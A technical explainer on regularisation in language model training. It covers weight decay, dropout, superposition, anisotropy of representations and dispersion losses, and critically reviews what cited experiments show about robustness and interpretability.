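# Regularisation signals in language model training: their effects on robustness and interpretability

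## What is a regularisation signal, and what would count as success?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train it on large amounts of writing, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network) so that the words that come next get a higher probability. Regularisation is anything developers add to that procedure to steer the result away from where prediction alone would take it. Older work on neural networks used the word only for a penalty term in the training loss. In *Regularization for Deep Learning*, Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017) extend it to any supplementary technique intended to improve results on unseen data.

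A regularisation signal is an extra term or constraint, applied during training, that shapes a model's weights, its internal vectors or its sensitivity to input. Some researchers hope that such signals will also make language models more robust and easier to understand. Better prediction does not guarantee either result, so each needs its own test.

### From a token to a loss

To process the text "The capital of France is Paris", a language model splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, then a feed-forward step transforms each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector. The vector at a given position after a given layer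 is called a hidden state, or representation. By the last layer, the hidden state at "is" must contain all the information the model will use to predict the next token, "Paris".

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes the last step as softmax(W_o h), where h is the final hidden state and W_o is a matrix with one row, the output embedding, for each item in the vocabulary. The product of a row with h is that item's score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If the correct token, "Paris", gets a probability of 0.25, the loss at this position is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. A probability of 1 would make the loss zero.

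Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in the next. The losses are 0.69 and 2.08, their mean is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. A model that always split its probability evenly among four tokens, one of them correct, would have the same perplexity.

### The full objective

With a regularisation term R, training minimises

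L = L_prediction + λR

where L_prediction is the average next-token loss and λ sets the strength of the addition. A term of this kind is an auxiliary loss. In the scheme of Kukačka and colleagues, R may depend on anything except the targets, which in a language model are the tokens that really came next. One can penalise large weights without knowing the right answer to anything.

Each training step moves the weights w a short way downhill:

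w_new = w − η(∇L_prediction + λ∇R)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step, and each gradient ∇ gives the direction in which its term rises fastest. Adding R therefore adds a second contribution to each step. Training tends towards a point where the two contributions cancel, which is usually not the point of lowest prediction loss. R mostly changes weights that have little effect on prediction and leaves those with a large effect roughly where they were. R can also be defined without referring to the weights directly. For example, if it measures how similar two hidden states are, the chain rule carries its gradient back to every weight that helped produce them. R is not used after training, so users run the same architecture with different weight values.

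Weight decay, the most familiar case, penalises half the sum of the squared weights, R = ½‖w‖². The gradient of this penalty is w, so each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty's strength, before applying the update from the prediction loss. Most developers of language models use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient using running averages of past gradients. AdamW subtracts ηλw separately, so the rescaling doesn't affect the decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default. At a learning rate of 0.0005, that removes 0.005% of a weight per step. Over 10,000 steps, a weight that received no gradient from the prediction loss would lose about 39% of its size.

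The reason for using weight decay has changed. When developers made many passes over a small dataset, it limited overfitting. Large language models are often trained in a single pass over their data, and Han and colleagues note that weight decay then mainly keeps the optimisation stable.

### What a signal can act on

Kukačka and colleagues sort penalties by the quantities they depend on. Their list has no separate entry for hidden states, which have since become a popular target in language models. Adding one gives four kinds of penalty.

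| Acts on | Example | The penalty rises when |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Weight decay | weights grow large |
| Representations | Dispersion loss | hidden states point the same way |
| Outputs | Penalty for departing from an earlier model | next-token probabilities drift from that model's |
| Change in output when the input changes | Jacobian penalty | a small change of input moves the output a lot |

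Sparsity penalties, which push most weights or most activations to zero, can belong to either of the first two rows.

Penalties on representations often use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*). The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71, as do (1, 0) and (100, 100), because length cancels out.

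The Jacobian penalty is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J, written ‖J‖², where J is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. The penalty expresses an assumption of smoothness, that nearby inputs should give nearby outputs. Tokens are discrete and can't change by small amounts, so in a language model the derivatives must be with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens.

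### Penalties, constraints, noise and architecture

A penalty discourages something by adding to the training loss, while a hard constraint forbids it. Under a penalty on length, a weight vector can still grow long if that improves prediction enough. If the training code instead cuts the vector back to length 1 after every step, it can't stay longer than that, however much prediction would improve. A change of architecture builds the restriction into the network. For example, a layer with very few neurons forces all information through those neurons, whatever the weights are. Kukačka and colleagues call this a hard bottleneck and treat the Jacobian penalty as its soft counterpart.

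Noise can regularise a model without adding a term R to the objective. Dropout, for example, sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each training step, so that no unit can depend on a particular other unit being present. Developers normally switch it off when training ends. Noise can still amount to a penalty. If developers add to the input a small random vector δ whose components are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the output moves by about Jδ. The expected square of that movement is σ²‖J‖², which is the Jacobian penalty with σ² in the role of λ. The match is approximate, but it means that adding noise and penalising the Jacobian may push a model the same way.

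Dropout has become less common in large-scale training. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compares models trained on a single pass through their data, with and without dropout. Those trained without it had lower loss, better grammatical judgement and better question answering after fine-tuning. At sufficient scale, they were also easier to edit with MEND, a method for changing individual facts in a trained model. The suggested explanation, which remains a hypothesis, is that dropout leads a network to store several copies of a fact in different places. If it is correct, dropout protects a network against missing parts but also makes its knowledge harder to locate.

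### Robust to what?

Robustness means keeping correct or safe behaviour when something changes, and a claim about it is empty until one knows what changed.

To test robustness to a new domain, a researcher might train a model on encyclopaedia articles, measure its accuracy on medical abstracts, and compare the drop with that of a model trained without the signal. To test robustness to perturbed input, the researcher misspells or paraphrases the questions, or shifts the token vectors slightly, and counts the answers that change. Hostile prompts are a harder case because someone searches for wording that makes the model do what its developers trained it to refuse, and the success rate depends on how long and how cleverly that person searches. Later fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset, changes the model instead of the input, so the researcher checks whether earlier behaviour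 survives.

Success on one robustness test is only weak evidence of success on another. Random typos test how a model behaves on average, while an attacker searches for the worst case. A model whose outputs vary smoothly around ordinary sentences may handle typos well but still fail on a long, strange prompt far from any ordinary sentence.

The word "robust" can also be applied to the wrong thing, such as a measurement instead of a model. In an appendix on distribution shift, Li and colleagues test three further question sets and find that a model's hidden states are broadly more spread out on questions it answers correctly. On the reading-comprehension set QuAIL, the average cosine distance in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rises from 0.066 when all the sampled answers are wrong to 0.089 when all are right. This is evidence that the measurement carries over to new data. However, the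 models were not trained with a dispersion term, so the test does not show whether such a term makes a model robust.

### Interpretable by which test?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it. Experiments usually test for less than this demanding standard requires.

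The easiest test is probe accuracy. A researcher trains a small classifier to read a property from the hidden states, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. High accuracy means the hidden states contain the information, but not necessarily that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, not causes. Causal intervention tests for causes directly, by changing the supposed past-tense direction and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

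Another test is whether individual units respond to a single concept. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and so are many attention heads. Researchers also measure circuit size, the number of parts the model needs to perform a task, on the reasoning that twenty connections are easier to follow than two thousand. Finally, people can read a description of a unit and try to predict which texts will activate it. These tests can give conflicting results. A small circuit may consist of parts nobody can describe, and a description may fit the examples a person saw but fail on the rest.

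### Three features in two dimensions

One reason units respond to several things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks that compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and are trained to recover x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is an adjustable offset.

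The best way to represent three equally important, rarely active features in two dimensions is as three unit vectors 120° apart, which form an equilateral triangle. The dot product of any two is −½. If b is zero and only feature 1 is active, the dot products with the three vectors are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the network recovers both features at half strength. If all three are active, the vectors sum to zero and the network outputs (0, 0, 0).

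The scheme therefore helps only when features are rarely active together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 0.7% of cases, so getting those cases wrong adds little to the network's total error. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, when features were active most of the time, the networks gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest.

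Interference is a nonzero dot product between two feature directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows why interference is worth accepting only with ReLU. In a purely linear network, the loss penalises every omitted feature and the square of every overlap. The triangle has six ordered pairs that each add ¼, for a loss of 1.5, whereas keeping two features at right angles and discarding the third gives a loss of 1. With ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active at a time, so the triangle's loss falls to zero. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) points out that positive overlaps do more damage because they can produce false activations that ReLU does not remove.

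The triangle makes the two neurons hard to interpret one at a time, because each responds to more than one feature. If feature 1 points along the first neuron, that neuron's value is 1 for feature 1 and −½ for each of the others, while the second neuron's values for the three features are 0, 0.87 and −0.87.

The triangle's three vectors have an average pairwise cosine similarity of −½, the lowest possible for three vectors. Inputs that each activate one of the features would therefore give hidden states as dispersed as three vectors can be, even though every feature in the network is in superposition, so dispersing hidden states does not necessarily untangle features.

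### Why better scores settle neither question

Perplexity depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a test text, and very different internals can produce the same probabilities. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word vectors. Multiplying all the vectors by an invertible matrix M, and the weights applied to them by the inverse of M, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The same is true of the final hidden state h. Because (W_o M⁻¹)(Mh) equals W_o h, every score stays the same, and so does the perplexity. But the transformation changes what each coordinate stands for and, for most choices of M, the cosine similarities. A linear probe could do equally well on both versions, but a count of single-concept neurons could be quite different.

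High accuracy is also a poor guide to whether people can follow a model's computation. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms. Researchers worked out how it did this only afterwards.

Perplexity and benchmark scores can miss failures of robustness because they are averages over a fixed set of ordinary cases. In another example from Sharkey and colleagues, image classifiers have scored well by recognising fish from the fingers of the anglers holding them, a shortcut that fails when a fish is photographed in the sea. Han and colleagues found a related gap in language models. They trained five groups of models with varying weight decay, then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. In four of the five groups, the setting with the lowest loss before fine-tuning was not the best one afterwards. For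 a Llama-2 model with 1 billion parameters, loss was lowest at a weight decay of 0.5, but reasoning after fine-tuning was best at 1.0. The experiment measured the ability to learn something new and did not test whether a model keeps what it learned earlier, which a model that changes easily might well do less.

Li and colleagues close their paper on dispersion by asking whether additional regularisation signals "might further strengthen model robustness and interpretability". "Further" implies that dispersion already improves both, but their experiments measured neither. They trained small models with a term that pushes hidden states apart and reported only perplexity for those models. In their limitations, they also leave open whether dispersion causes good prediction.

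## Do a language model's representations crowd together?

Since at least 2019, researchers have reported that vectors inside language models point in surprisingly similar directions. They haven't all measured the same set of vectors, though, and crowding in one set does not imply crowding in another. The word "embedding" covers at least three of these sets. The output embedding of a token such as "Paris" is the same whatever the text. The token representations are the hidden states at a given layer, one for each token in the text. The last-token representation is the hidden state at the final token alone, such as "is" in "The capital of France is", and researchers compare it with the last-token representations of other texts.

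Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, their cosine similarity is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so an average of 0.6 isn't due to chance. Researchers call a set of vectors isotropic if it varies equally in every direction and anisotropic otherwise, though in practice they often treat a high average cosine similarity as the sign of anisotropy.

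### How rare words end up in a narrow cone

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) examined the word vectors of a transformer that translates English into German. The model used weight tying, which means that one matrix supplies both the input and output embeddings. Almost every pair of words had a positive cosine similarity, and in a two-dimensional plot the vectors formed a narrow cone. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method, spread out around the origin instead.

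Their explanation starts from what one training step does to the output embeddings. If the final hidden state is h and the model gives word l a probability p_l, the next-token loss changes the embeddings as follows:

correct word: w ← w + η(1 − p)h

every other word: w_l ← w_l − ηp_l h

Training moves the correct word's vector towards the hidden state and all the other words' vectors away from it. Most words are rarely the correct one. Even "is" makes up only about 1% of the words in the translation data. Nearly every update to a rare word's vector therefore pushes it away from the hidden states of other words' contexts.

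Whether those pushes add up depends on where the hidden states lie. Suppose they are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The vector (−1, 0) has a dot product of −1 with each of them, so moving an unused word's embedding in that direction lowers the word's score at all three. Gao and colleagues call this a uniformly negative direction. If (−1, 0) were also a hidden state, no such direction would exist, because any move that lowered the score at (1, 0) would raise it at (−1, 0). They prove that a uniformly negative direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region containing them) does not contain the origin. They also argue that layer normalisation, which standardises each hidden state and then rescales and shifts it, makes this almost certain in practice. When such a direction exists, the loss keeps falling however far the embedding of a word that never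 appears in the training data moves along it.

Real words do appear, and weight decay stops their vectors growing forever. To cover this case, Gao and colleagues split the loss for a rare word's vector into a part from sentences without the word and a part from the small share ε of sentences that contain it. If the first part is strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and ε is small enough, the squared distance between that point and the best vector overall is at most

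4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

Here α is the minimum curvature of the bowl, B limits the size of the second part, and β limits its downward curvature. The bound shrinks to zero as ε does. Two rare words are both absent from almost all sentences, so their best vectors are nearly the same.

The derivation holds everything fixed except one word's vector, but in real training the hidden states change too. It uses the vectors only in their output role, so the same pushes would occur without weight tying. Tying matters because it also feeds the crowded vectors into the first layer. Gao and colleagues then trained models with a penalty on similar output embeddings, but their theory does not cover the hidden states in the intermediate layers.

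### Crowded hidden states can still differ

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of words sampled at random from different sentences, for each layer of GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that reads text in both directions) and ELMo (an older recurrent network). In a 12-layer GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then climbed to nearly 1 in the last layer, where the vectors for unrelated words pointed in almost the same direction. Every layer of BERT and ELMo above the input was also anisotropic, meaning that its vectors were not spread evenly across directions.

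These vectors still varied substantially with context. Ethayarajh also compared occurrences of the same word in different sentences, subtracting the average similarity of random words. The correction matters because, in a layer where random words have a similarity of 0.99, a score of 0.95 for "dog" means that its occurrences differ from one another more than unrelated words do. After the correction, a word's vector depended most on its context in GPT-2's last layer, which was also the most crowded, and the dependence was almost as strong as the measure allows. In GPT-2, words in the same sentence were no more alike than random words, but in BERT they were more alike.

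A large component shared by all the vectors would explain how both can be true. In a vocabulary of two words with output embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), each word's score is one coordinate of the hidden state. A word gets a probability of 0.9 when its score exceeds the other's by about 2.2. The hidden state (1.1, −1.1) does this for the first word and (−1.1, 1.1) for the second, and their cosine similarity is −1. Adding 5 to every coordinate gives (6.1, 3.9) and (3.9, 6.1). The differences between the scores, and therefore the probabilities, stay the same, but the cosine similarity rises to 0.91.

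Something like this seems to happen in real models. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports that Biś and colleagues made representations almost perfectly isotropic by subtracting their average vector. Biś and colleagues attributed this shared component, or drift, to the repeated pushes to rare words that Gao and colleagues had described.

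### Is crowding built into transformers?

Rare words do not seem to be the whole cause of crowding. If they were, models that work with characters or bytes should be much less crowded, because they have few rare symbols. Godey and colleagues tested several, and those that both read and predicted characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic than character-aware models that predicted whole words or fragments. In transformers for speech, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer of every model. Most vision transformers were anisotropic in some layers, but MiT appeared isotropic and ViT had low similarity throughout.

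Godey and colleagues then looked for a cause in attention. At each position, an attention step computes a query and a key, and the dot products of queries with keys determine how much information each position takes from the others. They took a single BERT-style layer with random, untrained weights and added the same random vector to all its inputs. The outputs were slightly more similar to one another than the inputs were, however long the added vector was. As they lengthened the vector, attention concentrated on fewer positions. In checkpoints from BERT's training, the average query and the average key gradually came to point in the same or opposite directions, which increases the magnitude of their dot products, and attention became more concentrated over the same period. On this account, crowding may help a model by letting it concentrate its attention on fewer positions.

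This is evidence of an association. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy, and in some of their models the size of the drift did not track the similarity across layers. An earlier version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), concluded only that anisotropy "may be" an inherent property of self-attention. Machina and Mercer reject the claim that anisotropy is inherent to transformers.

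If "inherent" means that every trained transformer must be crowded, MiT is a counterexample. Ethayarajh also found crowding in ELMo, which is not a transformer. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that transformer layers tend to make vectors more alike before any training, and that training can then strengthen or reverse this tendency.

### Larger models condense less

Liu and colleagues fed 100 sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into models of various sizes and calculated the cosine similarity between the representations of every pair of tokens in a sequence at each layer. In the smallest GPT-2, the similarities rose with depth until almost all were close to 1. They call this embedding condensation. Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, showed the same trend more weakly. In the largest GPT-2 and in Qwen3-32B, the similarities stayed moderate or fell after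 an early rise. The pattern of less condensation in larger models held within five model families and on text from three other datasets.

Liu and colleagues' main score is the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average cosine similarity. It measures how consistently similarity rises with depth, not how high it is. A model whose average rose steadily from 0.10 to 0.12 would score +1, the maximum, while one whose average fell steadily from 0.95 to 0.93 would score −1 despite being far more crowded. They also averaged the similarity over the last few layers and found the same trend with size, but a weaker one.

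Larger models usually have wider hidden states, which alone could produce the trend, because random vectors get closer to perpendicular as dimensions are added. Liu and colleagues consider two ways of widening a vector from GPT-2's 768 dimensions to the 1,600 of its largest version. Repeating the existing entries leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. Filling the new dimensions with random noise divides the similarity by more than 800, but only because their example starts with vectors of length 1, much shorter than the added noise. If the original entries were about as large as the new ones, the same formula would only roughly halve the similarity.

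A controlled experiment avoids the problem by training four GPT-2-like models on 1 billion tokens each and varying only the width of the feed-forward step, with the number of layers, the width of the hidden states and the data held fixed. The models with more parameters again condensed less. This is better evidence that size affects condensation than any comparison of published models. However, training lasted only about 1,900 steps at a low learning rate, so the wider models may simply have moved away from their starting point faster.

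Liu and colleagues' results for OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, keep that possibility open. Condensation was strongest at initialisation, when the weights were still random. As training continued, the correlation between depth and similarity fell and eventually turned negative. The finding agrees with Godey and colleagues' result for an untrained layer, and with a theoretical result cited by Liu and colleagues that token vectors cluster at a single point as an idealised transformer becomes infinitely deep.

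Gao and colleagues attribute crowding in the output embeddings of rare words to training, whereas Liu and colleagues tracked how hidden states change with depth. The two findings need not conflict, because training could crowd those embeddings while spreading out the hidden states.

### What the distillation result tests

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If large models resist condensation, a student might pick up that resistance from its teacher. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They found similar condensation in both and conclude that distillation does not remedy it.

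Liu and colleagues explain the result with a formula in which the student learns to match the teacher's logits, the scores before softmax. This loss constrains the student's outputs but not its hidden states. However, they did not train these students, and the explanation applies only if DeepSeek used logits. Developers also use "distillation" for ordinary fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote, which does not use the teacher's full set of scores. If DeepSeek did that, the comparison would provide no evidence about matching logits.

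In their own experiments, Li and colleagues treat distilled Qwen models as fine-tuned variants of Qwen2.5. If the students in the comparison also began as fully trained Qwen2.5 models, most of their geometry was in place before distillation began. The result would then show that a late round of training leaves condensation roughly unchanged, which is a narrower conclusion than "distillation does not help".

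### Texts that a model predicts well are more spread out

Li and colleagues sampled 100,000 text segments of 512 tokens, calculated a language model's perplexity on each, and sorted the segments by perplexity into groups of about 100. For groups spaced evenly from low to high perplexity, they measured dispersion, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the segments' last-token vectors in the final layer. Groups with lower perplexity were more dispersed. This held for Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen models, on Wikipedia articles, news and medical papers. The Vendi score, another measure of diversity, showed the same trend in three Llama models.

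In a 1-billion-parameter Llama, perplexity and dispersion had no clear relationship in the early layers, but one appeared in later layers and strengthened with depth. Li and colleagues compared models before and after pretraining and found that the relationship emerged mainly through training.

They also asked whether the spread comes only from separating unrelated texts. They found 500 ten-token phrases that each occur at least 100 times in WikiText-103, and for each phrase they collected 100 of the passages that lead up to it, forming a cluster of similar contexts with the same continuation. During training, the distance between clusters grew, and so did the distance between passages within a cluster, while the loss fell. According to an appendix, this training consisted of fine-tuning an already trained Llama on WikiText-103 for five passes. The clusters came from the same corpus, so the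 model may have been learning to tell apart passages it had seen repeatedly. The experiment does not show how clusters develop when a model first learns language.

The spread, or dispersion, of a model's representations depends heavily on where one measures it. In the last block of GPT-2 medium, dispersion was about 0.66 after the attention step and 0.19 after the next feed-forward step. A description of a model as "dispersed" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the layer, the step within that layer and the texts used.

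### Why the correlation does not show a cause

Good prediction could cause dispersion, rather than dispersion causing good prediction. In the two-word vocabulary with a shared component of 5, suppose two contexts have different correct words. If the model gives the correct word a probability of only 0.6 in each, the hidden states are about (5.2, 4.8) and (4.8, 5.2), with a cosine similarity of 0.997. Raising the probability to 0.9 requires about (6.1, 3.9) and (3.9, 6.1), with a similarity of 0.91. Confident predictions of different words force the hidden states apart, so a group of easy texts with varied continuations would be more dispersed even if dispersion didn't help the model. This can't fully explain dispersion, because the passages in Li and colleagues' clusters spread out despite having the same next word.

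Easy segments may also differ from hard ones in subject or style, and either could affect both perplexity and dispersion. Measurements taken over the course of training have a similar weakness, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. This could explain why Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.90 and 0.95 between the spread of certain output embeddings and scores in mathematics and programming across 30 checkpoints of an earlier OLMo model.

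Dispersion and perplexity can also rise together, contrary to the main correlation. Li and colleagues assembled groups of 100 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark with different shares of correct answers. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama, dispersion rose from 0.040 when all the answers were wrong to 0.061 when all were right. Perplexity on the questions also rose, from 20.6 to 21.8, so the more dispersed questions were slightly harder to predict as text. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that dispersion carries information that perplexity does not.

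In their published abstract, Li and colleagues propose using dispersion to rank examples by difficulty without labels, but their experiments support a more limited claim. Dispersion is measured across a set of vectors, so a single question has no dispersion, and the researchers used the correct answers to form the groups they ranked. Someone with unlabelled questions would need another way to form groups.

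Comparisons between models are even less reliable. On the QuAIL reading questions, the 1-billion-parameter Llama had a dispersion of about 0.19 whether its answers were right or wrong, more than twice the 8-billion-parameter model's highest value. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the larger model had the higher dispersion. Larger models therefore do not consistently spread different texts further apart. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues, who compared tokens within a text.

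Li and colleagues also rank Qwen models by a "dispersion gap", which adds the average distance between the output embeddings of digits to their average distance from ordinary words. They report that this ranking exactly matches the models' ranking by mathematical accuracy. Their cosine-distance figures support this only among models of the same size. The plain 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has a gap of 1.256 and solves 35% of the problems, while a distilled 14-billion-parameter version has a slightly smaller gap, 1.251, and solves 94%.

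A causal claim requires an experiment that deliberately changes dispersion and compares the resulting model with one otherwise trained the same way. Both groups tried this on small models by adding a dispersion term to the training loss.

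## Does pushing representations apart improve a model?

Adding a term that spreads vectors apart has usually lowered perplexity or raised benchmark scores slightly, at least in small models. But many of these gains are no bigger than the effect of choosing a different learning rate or re-running the baseline on different software, so how much they show depends on what each experiment compared.

### Penalties on output embeddings

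Gao and colleagues, who traced the crowding of output embeddings to rare words, tried to reverse it by penalising the average cosine similarity between those embeddings:

R = (1/N²) Σ_{i≠j} ŵ_i · ŵ_j

Here N is the number of words in the vocabulary and ŵ_i is the embedding of word i, scaled to length 1. They set λ to 1 and trained AWD-LSTM, a recurrent network, on WikiText-2, which contains about 2 million words from Wikipedia. The penalty lowered test perplexity from 66.0 to 65.2, and from 65.8 to 64.1 after a second round of training on the same text. With a cache, which raises the probability of words that appeared recently, perplexity fell from 52.0 to 50.0. The penalty also raised a small transformer's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by about one point in both directions between English and German.

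The perplexity gains look much smaller in a later comparison. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained the same network with and without the penalty, using one version of the software throughout. The penalty made test perplexity slightly worse after the first round of training (65.54 against 65.39) and slightly better after the second (64.13 against 64.30). The penalised model's 64.13 matches the 64.1 that Gao and colleagues reported, but the baseline was 1.5 points better than theirs. Gao and colleagues had credited their baseline to the paper that introduced AWD-LSTM, and Zhang and colleagues warn that copying figures from older papers can make a comparison unfair. On Penn Treebank, another small dataset, Zhang and colleagues lowered a baseline's test perplexity from 56.18 to 54.94 just by switching to a newer version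 of PyTorch. The cosine penalty never gained more than 0.27 points in their eight comparisons, though none of these included a cache.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the penalty can fail. For a word that never appears in the training data, the prediction loss keeps falling as its vector w moves in a uniformly negative direction, away from all the hidden states. The part of the penalty that involves w is ŵ · c, where c is the sum of the other words' unit vectors multiplied by 2λ/N². This part depends only on the direction of w, not its length, and is lowest when w points directly away from c. If that direction is uniformly negative, minimising both terms moves w the same way, and its length still grows without limit. All unused words then have nearly the same best direction, so they can still crowd together.

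This is likely to happen because training moves the words that do appear towards the hidden states that predict them. Their average therefore tends to point the same way as the hidden states, and its opposite tends to be uniformly negative. A second result covers other positions of c. With λ = 1, the best vector is still uniformly negative if every alternative would give the unused word an average probability above roughly 4/N. Zhang and colleagues report that many rare words in their trained models meet this condition. At most about a quarter of the vocabulary can meet it, however, because average probabilities sum to 1 across all words.

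Their alternative, Laplacian regularisation, pulls vectors together:

R = (1/(2N²)) Σ_{i,j} s_ij ‖w_i − w_j‖²

The weight s_ij is the cosine similarity between the hidden states from which the model predicts words i and j. Words that occur in similar contexts therefore get similar embeddings, whereas the cosine penalty pushes synonyms apart as readily as unrelated words. If the weights are positive, an infinitely long vector would have an infinite penalty, so each vector's length stays finite. Zhang and colleagues could not prove that the vectors also leave the narrow cone. If λ is too large, all the embeddings cluster together, and in one experiment on WikiText-2 with λ = 1, training did not converge.

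At smaller strengths, the Laplacian penalty lowered test perplexity in seven of the eight comparisons, by up to 0.83 points. The embeddings also looked more evenly spread in a two-dimensional plot. A penalty that pulls related words together did somewhat better than one that pushes all words apart, so it is doubtful that spreading all words out is what helps.

### Controlling the whole matrix

The embeddings can also be spread without comparing pairs of words. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, write the output embedding matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular and have length 1. The diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, which measure how far the embeddings extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If the first is much larger than the rest, the embeddings lie mostly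 along one line. One version of their penalty is

R = Σ_k (σ_k − c k^(−γ))²

which keeps the singular values close to a curve that declines slowly. With γ = 1, for example, the second target is half the first, and the third is a third of it.

They also derive an upper limit on the loss on new text, which makes the choice of γ a trade-off. A slower decline gives the matrix more freedom to fit the training text but allows a larger gap between performance on that text and on new text. According to this theory, a perfectly even spread need not be best.

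On WikiText-2, Wang and colleagues report that spectrum control reduced AWD-LSTM's test perplexity by 2.3 to 2.9 points. Judging by their figures, they used the same baseline as Gao and colleagues. The 2.9-point reduction, measured after the second round of training, would be only about 1.4 points against the baseline that Zhang and colleagues re-ran. Spectrum control also helped Transformer-XL, a transformer for long texts, on WikiText-103, which has about 50 times as much text as WikiText-2. Perplexity fell by 0.9 points in a 4-layer model and by 0.8 in a 16-layer one. These results are better evidence for present-day models because they come from a transformer trained on more text.

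Centring removes the shared part of the output embeddings by subtracting their average μ from each one. The score of word l changes from w_l · h to w_l · h − μ · h. Every word's score changes by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same, but the cosine similarities between embeddings can change substantially.

Centring the output embeddings during training is meant to keep training stable. A component shared by all the output embeddings can grow without affecting the predictions and make all the scores very large. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, they may then lose the small differences between scores that determine the probabilities. In a model without weight tying, centring the output embeddings after training does not change its predictions. Crowded output embeddings therefore do not necessarily mean that a model predicts poorly, and removing the crowding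 will not necessarily improve its predictions.

### Two losses for hidden states

The more recent experiments act on hidden states. Li and colleagues take all the final-layer hidden states in a training batch, scale each to length 1, and calculate their average pairwise cosine distance:

d = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} (1 − ĥ_i · ĥ_j)

Here n is the number of hidden states and ĥ_i is the i-th one after scaling. The model trains on L_prediction − λd, so a larger distance lowers the loss. Li and colleagues describe this as a simplified contrastive loss. Contrastive losses usually pull related examples together and push others apart, but this one pushes every pair apart, including tokens with nearly the same meaning in nearly the same context.

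A batch of 64 sequences of 512 tokens contains 32,768 hidden states, or about 537 million pairs. There is no need to compare them one by one. If S is the sum of the scaled vectors, ‖S‖² equals the sum of the dot products of all the pairs plus n, so

d = (n² − ‖S‖²) / (n(n − 1))

Gao and colleagues use the same shortcut for output embeddings. It makes the amount of computation proportional to the number of vectors instead of its square. It also shows that the loss depends only on the length of S, the sum of the scaled vectors. Training lowers the loss by making these vectors cancel out, and every arrangement in which they sum to zero has the same loss.

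The loss therefore acts mainly on the component that the hidden states share. In the earlier two-word vocabulary example, subtracting the 5 shared by every coordinate would completely satisfy the push-away loss without changing the model's predictions.

Liu and colleagues use a different formula:

L_disp = log Σ_{i≠j} exp(−D_ij/τ), where D_ij = θ_ij/π

The angle between vectors i and j is θ_ij, so D_ij ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss is calculated among the tokens of each sequence, combined across all layers, and added to the prediction loss with a weight of λ.

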